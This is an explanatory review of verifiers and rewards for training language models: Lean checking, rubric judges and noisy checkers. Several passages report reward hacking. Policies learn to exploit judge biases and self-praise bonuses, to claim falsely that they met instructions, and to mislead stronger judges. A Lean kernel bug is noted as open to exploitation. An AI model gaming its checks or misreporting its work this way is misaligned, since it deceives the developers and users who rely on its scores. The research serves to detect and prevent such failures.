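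A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement matches the intended problem. For example, Lean would accept a proof that 100 − 10 − 5 = 85, but that equation leaves out why the discount on Lena's bill is ten dollars.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a subtler case in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A short Lean version that uses "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove that version, so people would discover the mistake. A version that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

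Readers can usually check a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. He also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers could easily assume it did.

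### Lean as a step critic

Lean can also reward single steps, without rollouts or human labels. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used the error messages Lean produces for each command in a proof. If the whole proof passes, every step gets a reward of 1. If it fails, the steps before the first error get one fixed value, and the faulty step and everything after it get another. Training takes each step's reward, subtracts the fraction of the group's proofs that passed, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof. When every proof in a group fails, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but these step rewards can still distinguish the steps before the first error from the rest.

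Lean's messages can't replace a value function, because a proof can keep deriving true facts without making an error or getting any closer to the theorem.

Kim and Yun tested two 7-billion-parameter policies on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate ones. With 64 attempts per problem, the better policy went from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F and from 19.1% to 19.0% on ProofNet. Scores rose by 0.6 to 2.5 points in seven of eight comparisons, which covered both policies, both tests and two limits on attempts. Even error-free step labels have therefore brought only modest improvements so far. These gains include the effect of the additional training, although they report that step rewards also beat rewards for complete proofs alone in most settings.

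### Checking the checker

Lean's verdicts depend on its kernel, the small program that performs the final check. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a programming mistake in the kernel. The proof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated mistake in that checker. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after a colleague reported the bug.

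A policy that trains on Lean's verdicts could in principle find such bugs and earn rewards for false proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to. But AI models had become very good at finding these bugs, so he set out to build a checker with a proof of its own reliability.

Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and the proof under Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows everything con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that the underlying set theory is. This is a far stronger guarantee than a learned meta-verifier can give, because it covers every proof that could be submitted. It doesn't cover mistakes in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner also used AI to translate the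 checker into the programming language Rust, where the same mistakes are unlikely to occur.

These checkers soon had a very large proof to examine. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four grounds:

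1. The statement was the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof.
3. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and its Rust version.

The third check was for a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem, and the fourth was for bugs like the one in July. Together they established within a day that the proof is correct, but not why the hypothesis is true. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

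On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it by hand in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean cannot check. Within hours, readers who had put the draft through AI models reported problems in it.

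## 2025 to 2026: replacing one subjective score with many written criteria

A critic can check a proof one step at a time, but a judge that gives an essay 7 out of 10 has to consider everything at once. Since 2025, many developers have instead given the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria with weights. For the essay on closing the main street to cars, the judge might check whether the writer takes a position, discusses the shopkeepers and stays within a word limit. A formula then combines these verdicts into a reward.

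### Turning verdicts into a reward

Suppose the local newspaper wants at most 600 words, and the judge reaches these verdicts on one essay:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the essay meet it? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position on the closure | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Discusses the effect on shopkeepers | 3 | No | 0 |
| Stays within 600 words | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Contains an invented statistic | −4 | Yes | −4 |

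The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the essay meets, divided by the total of the positive weights:

reward = (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3

The fourth criterion describes a fault, so meeting it lowers the score. Without the invented statistic, the essay would get 0.7. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that training on checked answers is a special case of this method, in which the rubric's only criterion is that the final answer is right.

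When the reward adds up the weights of the criteria met, a policy can offset a fault on one criterion by meeting others. If the essay kept the invented statistic but gained a paragraph about shopkeepers, its reward would double to 0.6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a route to reward hacking, because a policy can miss a critical criterion and recover the reward on easier ones.

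Researchers use several versions of the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also gives credit for avoiding a fault and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so the same essay would score (5 + 2)/14 = 0.5. This makes no difference with GRPO, because the change only shifts and rescales the total, which leaves the advantages unchanged. Raising negative rewards to zero, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does, can make a difference, because an essay that meets only the fourth criterion would then score the same as one that meets none, and training would not favor the honest one.

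### The first experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models had written an average of 7.5 criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged 16 responses at a time. The best rubric method outperformed a baseline in which the same judge scored responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The relative improvement was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

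A second experiment helps explain the medical gain. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when scoring responses | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
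| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Comparing against a good answer added almost 8 points by itself, about as much as using a rubric written without such an answer. Using the answer to write the rubric added another 4 points.

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole list of criteria and then gave a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights, a method Gunjal and colleagues call more transparent but sometimes brittle. Their results therefore give stronger support for guiding a judge with written criteria than for adding up weighted verdicts. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to write answers that this judge scores highly would have had an advantage. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is less open to this objection because its questions have known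 answers.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used 130,000 real requests to chatbots. For each request, a 72-billion-parameter model examined several responses of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail and turned these into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. The same model then scored each of two new responses 25 times on every question, and the researchers averaged the scores. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better response.

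The policy improved on all five tests, which no other method tested did. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements a response satisfies, its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the judge scored responses without a checklist, training lowered the score to 76.1%. The judge and training method were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence for the checklist itself. The advantage over trained reward models was less consistent. One of them reached 83.5% on InFoBench, and another did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

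### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench. Few projects can get that much expert time, so developers usually have language models write the rubrics. A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge of paired responses on two benchmarks. JudgeBench mostly covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and the other benchmark records which chatbot response people preferred.

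| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench accuracy | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample responses in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined | 73.3% | 73.7% |

For the refined rubric, a model proposes criteria after reading eight sample responses. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Discusses the effects on the town", for example, might become separate criteria about shopkeepers, bus passengers and traffic on nearby streets. The method discards criteria that repeat others or favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

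A longer list doesn't necessarily contain much more information. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on the judge's error rate that depends on how strongly the criteria's mistakes are correlated. If *m* equally useful criteria have equal weights and a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, the limit is the same as for

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent criteria. With ρ = 0.5, twenty criteria are worth only 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. It also assumes that the stronger model's responses are better, which is reasonable for mathematics but less obviously so for the style of an essay.

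*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Several models draft criteria from sample responses, another step merges the drafts, and a model then adds harder criteria based on what makes the best responses exceptional. Prompts that ask for writing have more than 30 criteria on average. Replacing only the criteria for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1.

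Their best 14-billion-parameter policy scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 46.7 for the developer's released version of the same model and 67.2 for GPT-5. On a creative-writing test, it scored 70.4, compared with 64.6 for the released version and 84.0 for GPT-5. Rubrics helped much more in medicine than in creative writing.

Criteria written from sample responses can miss a requirement that every sample meets or every sample breaks. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, therefore trained a model to write criteria from the request alone, after reasoning about what the user needs. On requests with specific instructions, 48.3% of its criteria matched an expert-written criterion, compared with 31.9% for the better of two models that had learned from contrasting responses. So the poor rubrics in Shen and colleagues' second row probably reflect both the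 lack of samples and how the model wrote them.

### A judge that can count

Some criteria need no subjective judgement, but language models still get them wrong. One request in Liu and Wang's tests asked for a response containing the letter *p* at least 15 times. The first response had 16 and the second had 13. A judge that only read the text preferred the second in all six trials. Liu and Wang's judge, ReVeR, wrote a short Python program to count the letters and chose correctly every time.

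ReVeR's rubrics separate hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, from principles, which it can satisfy to some degree. Each hard rule is worth one point, and all the principles together are worth less than one. An essay that breaks a 600-word limit therefore can't make up the lost point with lively prose, though it could by meeting another hard rule.

The programs also make it harder for a policy to hack the reward by claiming to have met the requirements, since writing "this essay is under 600 words" doesn't change a program's word count. Liu and Wang trained a policy with an earlier judge that could only read the text, and 56 of the policy's 541 responses on an instruction-following test claimed to meet the requirements, compared with one before training. The share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, although its win rate on Arena-Hard,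 a test in which a language model compares answers, rose from 52.9% to 62.0%. When trained with ReVeR as the judge instead, the policy followed every instruction on 76.0% of the prompts.

Viswanathan and colleagues also used programs to check mechanical criteria, but averaged each program's result with the judge's score. If the judge miscounted the words in a response, the error still affected the reward.

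### Crediting the words that earned the verdict

A rubric records which criteria a response meets but not which sentences were responsible. GRPO therefore gives equal credit to the invented statistic and the well-argued opening in the essay. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to divide the reward more precisely without training a step critic.

After the judge decides that a response meets a criterion, their method estimates how much each token contributed to that verdict. It multiplies the numbers that represent the token inside the judge by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the verdict's probability is to small changes in those numbers. It then converts the results into shares that add up to 1. If the judge accepts "takes a clear position", which is worth 5 points, and the shares of the tokens in the opening sentence total 0.6, that sentence receives 3 of the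 5 points.

The judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, ordinary GRPO raised the HealthBench score from 32.2 to 39.5, and Grad2Reward raised it to 44.5. For an 8-billion-parameter policy that started at 45.5, GRPO reached 47.8 and Grad2Reward reached 51.1. Replacing the smaller policy's judge with a 30-billion-parameter model added only 1.4 points.

The shares measure what influenced the judge, which may not be what made the response good. If a confident phrase leads the judge to accept a weak essay, that phrase could receive most of the reward. The policy would then learn to use the phrase more quickly with finer rewards than with coarser ones.

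### When the judge misreads a criterion

Rubric training can fail because the judge gives wrong verdicts or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three leading models from different companies, none of them used in training, checked the verdicts.

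Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on about 92% of both. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were false accepts.

The researchers then looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With the weak judge, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these early in medical training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. After step 200, the medical policy trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain, while its training reward continued to rise.

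The false accepts were of three types, which occurred about equally often. Here is how each might look for an essay about the main street:

| Mistake | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | Discusses shopkeepers and bus passengers | A paragraph about shopkeepers only |
| Treats implied content as stated | Explains why trade might fall | A remark that trade might fall |
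| Accepts something related | Proposes a one-month trial closure | A general call for caution |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Shorter criteria with one requirement each should therefore help either judge, though only with the first type of mistake.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the likelihood stopped rising midway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked.

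Judges have biases that apply to many criteria at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to see how a policy would find them. They gave a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a special format. They tested each feature on both medical and instruction-following prompts, with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

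The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between training steps 68 and 478. It did so sooner when good responses already tended to contain the rewarded feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding good answers also makes such a feature more common, so the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it. This pattern is based on only six cases, but it fits what happens with length, since thorough answers are often long.

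On the task the policy was learning, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas ordinary rubric training raised it to 47.4. General tests were less reliable at showing the problem. After instruction-following training, for example, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5.

Judges that reason before scoring seemed harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) again used a stronger model's scores as the ground truth. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges of up to 14 billion parameters eventually got high scores from their own judge but low scores from the stronger model. When the judges had learned to reason from the stronger model's reasoning, the policies' scores from the stronger model rose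 too.

When the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, however, they found that it had learned to mislead both judges instead of answering the requests. This policy, with only 8 billion parameters, also misled GPT-4.1 on a public creative-writing test, where it scored 89.6% and placed above Gemini 2.5. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote the stronger judge's instructions to describe it. Good scores from a second, stronger judge are therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved unless somebody also reads its outputs.

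Rubrics didn't prevent this kind of failure. Liu and colleagues gave an ordinary judge criteria that the stronger model had written for each request. Before the judge was trained, this raised its agreement with the stronger model from 41.7 to 60.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. After training, it raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge. Combining several judges may help, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) cautions that this reduces the biases of individual judges but not the ones they share.

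### When the criteria leave something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from before and after medical training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

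Completeness had risen by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Conciseness is partly a matter of taste, and the panel may value it more than patients or doctors would. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, although the evidence for it also comes from models.

The rubrics' weighting may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the response avoided a fault. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Its responses also became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a correlation,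 and they didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would stop the decline.

The finding also bears on the medical gains reported by Gunjal and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who both relied heavily on HealthBench. HealthBench's criteria, though written by physicians, give 76% of their weight to things a response should contain. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench, while the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the original policy. A high HealthBench score therefore can't rule out this failure.

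Penalties are an obvious remedy, but they are hard to write well. Gunjal and colleagues found that their policy scored 37.2% with or without the criteria for common pitfalls. They suggest that writers of such criteria have to predict how a model will fail, and that models are not good at this. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed early on that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They therefore added one criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that required a direct answer without irrelevant material.

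Other methods try to make an incomplete list harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training, so the policy can't always optimise for exactly the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. Random omission can't add a missing criterion, so a rubric that has no criterion for false claims still needs to be repaired.

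### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers usually choose a judge by how often its verdicts match those of people or stronger models. In September 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues reported in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that the more accurate judge does not always train the better policy. They used the same reward formula as in the essay example and varied whether the judge answered true or false on each criterion or rated the response from 0 to 10.

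With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings agreed with three stronger models less often than the true-or-false verdicts did, but training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker judge of 3 billion parameters, ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight.

The likely explanation is that ratings produce fewer ties. Suppose six of eight essays get a reward of 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are then tied, and GRPO can't learn which of the six is best. If the judge rates their positions from 6 to 9 instead of marking them all "true", the rewards differ and training can favour the clearer ones. Some of these ratings will be wrong, but they can still be useful on average.

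The differences were small. On HealthBench, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.269 with ratings and 0.261 with true-or-false verdicts, and many other gaps were within the variation between runs. The researchers also had to adapt their accuracy measure to ratings, so the two kinds of verdict are not perfectly comparable. The result is a reason not to judge a judge by accuracy alone, but it is not good evidence that ratings are generally better.

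The order of the judge's output also mattered. In 12 of 16 settings, the best policy came from a judge that gave its verdict before its reasons. Proof critics usually give their reasons first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken comment and then give a verdict to match it.

Liu and Wang found a clearer mismatch between accuracy and training results in two earlier judges that compare responses in pairs. With GRPO, the judge with 66.3% average accuracy produced a policy that scored 51.8, below its starting score of 53.9, while the judge with 63.9% accuracy produced one that scored 55.1. The more accurate judge's policy was the one that learned to claim it had followed instructions. With DPO, which trained on a fixed set of responses, the more accurate judge's policy scored slightly higher than the other's, 55.5 to 55.1. A test on fixed responses can't show how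 a judge will score the new responses that a policy generates as it is trained to get higher scores from that judge.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives another example, a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better policies. Large differences in accuracy still matter, as they did for Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter judge to 66.2 with a 120-billion-parameter one. However, *QUBRIC* (2026) found little difference between policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model. Accuracy probably matters most until the judge can apply the rubric reliably. After that, the number of ties and how easily a policy can exploit the judge's remaining mistakes may matter more.

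### What a rubric can settle

Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a middle ground between answer checking, which suits few tasks, and preference rankings, which show little about why one response won. A developer can read the criteria and see which ones the judge marked as failed. In the team's tests, rubrics brought judges of every size closer to human preferences, and small judges improved most. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, adds that rubrics can improve training even where answers are checkable, by penalising false reasoning that reaches a correct answer. For example, a criterion against using false rules could lower the reward for Lena's solution even though its answer of $85 is correct.

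Mahmoud and colleagues object that a policy trained this way learns to pass the rubric as a particular judge applies it, which is only a proxy for answering well. They also think the imbalance in their rubrics will be hard to avoid, because writers can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or overconfident.

The evidence supports both positions, depending on which part of quality is being judged. A program can check whether the essay has more than 600 words. Deciding whether it discusses shopkeepers or contains an invented statistic takes some judgement, but people who disagree can point to the paragraph or look up the figure. Agreement on such questions is still imperfect. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored around 80 out of 100 for agreement with expert graders, about the same as experts score with one another.

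A criterion such as "makes a persuasive case" specifies what the judge should look for, but it is harder to check because two people can read the same essay and disagree about whether it persuades. Liu and Wang found that their judge was less accurate on pairs decided by such principles than on pairs decided by hard rules. Their best rubric writer also reproduced 47% of the experts' criteria for requests with specific instructions but only 31% for ordinary chat, where it is less clear what a good answer requires. This fits the training results, where rubrics helped most with medical answers and explicit instructions and less with creative writing.

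The choice of criteria and weights depends on what people value, however reliable the judge is. In the earlier example, sixty readers preferred a short, forceful essay about the main street and forty preferred a longer, more cautious one. Suppose they all agree that only the forceful essay takes a firm position and only the cautious one answers the main objection. If these criteria have weights of 5 and 2, the forceful essay scores 5/7, or 0.71, and the cautious one 0.29. Swapping the weights reverses the result. The readers can see from the rubric what they disagree about, which a single score would have hidden, but they can't use it to choose the weights. In both of the 2025 experiments, a language model assigned each criterion's importance.

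## 2025 to 2026: how a critic's errors pass into the model it trains

Answer checkers, step critics and rubric judges all get some verdicts wrong, and a policy that trains on the verdicts trains on the mistakes too. The damage depends on how often the critic errs and how good the policy already is, but even more on whether the policy can learn to produce the kind of output that the critic misjudges.

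### What a filter lets through

In filtered fine-tuning, the policy trains only on the solutions that the critic accepts, so the critic's precision is the share of the training data that is right. Let *p* be the share of the policy's solutions that are right, *a* the critic's recall, and *f* its false-accept rate, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Precision is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

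A critic might accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If the policy solves 70% of its problems, the critic accepts 63 correct and 9 wrong solutions out of every 100, so 87.5% of the training data is correct. If the policy solves only 20%, the critic accepts 18 correct and 24 wrong solutions, so only 43% of the training data is correct.

The critic triples the odds of a correct solution in both cases, from 7:3 to 7:1 in the first and from 1:4 to 3:4 in the second. Even the 43% is better than the policy's own 20%. If fine-tuning passed the whole improvement on to the policy, the next two rounds would produce training data that was 69% and then 87% correct.

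That assumes the errors are random, so that every wrong solution has the same 30% chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that the critic always accepts one kind of wrong solution, such as those that treat a 10 percent discount as ten dollars off, and rejects all others. If this kind makes up 30% of the wrong solutions at the start, the critic's initial error rates are the same as before, and the first round again gives 18 right and 24 wrong. But all 24 wrong solutions now contain the mistake that the critic accepts, and the policy learns to make it. In the second round the critic accepts every wrong solution and 90% of the right ones, so the share of right solutions falls from 43% to 40%. After the third round it is 38%, compared with 87% when the errors were random.

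A critic's error rates can also change because the policy improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini grade GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. If a critic accepted 90% of right solutions, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is right by 7.5 at the first rate but by only 1.6 at the second.

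In the same study, a stronger model corrected the answers that the critic rejected, and a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the corrections. The critic's estimate of the error rate in the answers delivered to users stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Training had made the policy worse, but the critic's estimates did not show this. This was a single training run, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

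### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Reinforcement learning uses rejected solutions as well as accepted ones, so false rejections matter more than they do in filtering. Let *m* be the false-rejection rate. With random errors, a right solution earns an average reward of 1 − *m* and a wrong one earns *f*. The difference between them is

*J* = 1 − *f* − *m*

With a perfect checker, *J* is 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so only differences within the group count. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the average reward is *f* + *Jp*. A right answer scores *J*(1 − *p*) above the average and a wrong one scores *Jp* below it. Both gaps are *J* times what a perfect checker would give. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

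Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied two kinds of answer checker. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies from October 2026, gives their error rates on MATH-500:

| Answer checker | False accepts | False rejections | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |

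A rule-based checker may reject 12/36, for example, because the answer key has 1/3. The language model's random errors would leave about half the learning signal. The difference is larger in filtered fine-tuning, because the rule-based checker lets through no wrong solutions, while the language model multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only 2.5. Newer checkers, such as the one Dekoninck and colleagues adopted in August 2026, can be much better than either.

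Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where training ends if it continues indefinitely with random errors. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share *w* of wrong answers to a question changes at the rate

−η · (*J* / σ) · *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here η sets the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except *J* is positive, so *J* alone determines the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, however weak the signal. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs with different amounts of noise, and the switch occurred at *J* = 0, as predicted.

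The formula also shows two limits. A policy that never solves a problem has *w* = 1, so the rate is zero and even a perfect checker can't help. False rejections make the last mistakes slow to remove, because they stop σ from shrinking as the policy approaches perfection, which would strengthen the signal. A tenfold cut in wrong answers then takes ten times as long instead of about three times.

Real training runs stop long before the policy is perfect. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at *J* = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the opposite on GSM8K, where false rejections did more harm. It also found that sampling more answers per question didn't close the gap with clean training, which shows that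 extra sampling is a poor substitute for a better checker. This result doesn't directly test Rad and colleagues' prediction about longer training, because more samples make the group's average less noisy but leave *J* unchanged.

### Is a noisy checker good enough?

Several studies have concluded that policies can learn despite a great deal of error in the feedback. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the answer checker's verdicts on randomly chosen questions. With verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, *J* is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no verdicts were reversed. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed.

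This is less impressive given another of their experiments, in which the policy still reached 70.2% before declining when they rewarded it only for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Most of the gain evidently didn't depend on rewarding right answers. Qwen2.5-7B could probably already solve many of these problems and mainly had to learn to set out its work.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a similar puzzle. Random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. That model may also have been trained on the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A test is a poor measure of the harm done by wrong rewards if even random rewards raise scores on it.

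Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used short programming tasks instead, with unit tests as the true checker. They reversed the verdicts on a question's whole group of answers with probability *q*. A reversal turns every advantage *A* into −*A*, so the average is

(1 − *q*)*A* − *qA* = (1 − 2*q*)*A*

which is again *J* times *A*. With up to 20% of groups reversed, Qwen3-8B scored within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with true verdicts, and with 30% it lost about 2 points. But there were only 90 test problems, and at 20% the uncertainty ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

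Reversing the verdicts on single answers seems to do more harm than reversing them for whole groups. With 10% reversed, the best score was 86.4% for single answers and 89.1% for whole groups, although few runs support this. A likely reason is that single reversals affect more groups. If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of a reversed verdict, 57% of groups contain at least one, compared with 10% when whole groups are reversed.

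Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 70.4%, and its true score later fell while the judge's rewards rose. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The paper's optimistic title is therefore accurate for random errors and the larger judge, but not for the smaller judge.

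*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 judges on rubrics in medicine, law and finance, using three leading models to score the trained policies. Training with Gemma 4 26B gave results on average only 1 point below those from the best judge, at about 1% of the leading models' estimated grading cost. Gemma's agreement with the leading models doesn't explain this result. On difficult medical questions, Gemma and Qwen3-8B both scored about 0.76 on a measure of agreement that combines precision and recall, yet training with Gemma worked well and training with Qwen3-8B left the policy worse than before. The study didn't establish why, but two judges can agree with a reference equally often and still make very different mistakes.

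Zhu and Kang (2026) concluded in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that wrong labels harm training. Earlier work had reported good results from labels that were supposedly 100% wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that some of those labels were correct. After they rechecked the data, a policy trained on labels that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on clean labels. Algorithms designed to cope with noise did no better than ordinary GRPO. On a task that turns questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered performance by 5–12%.

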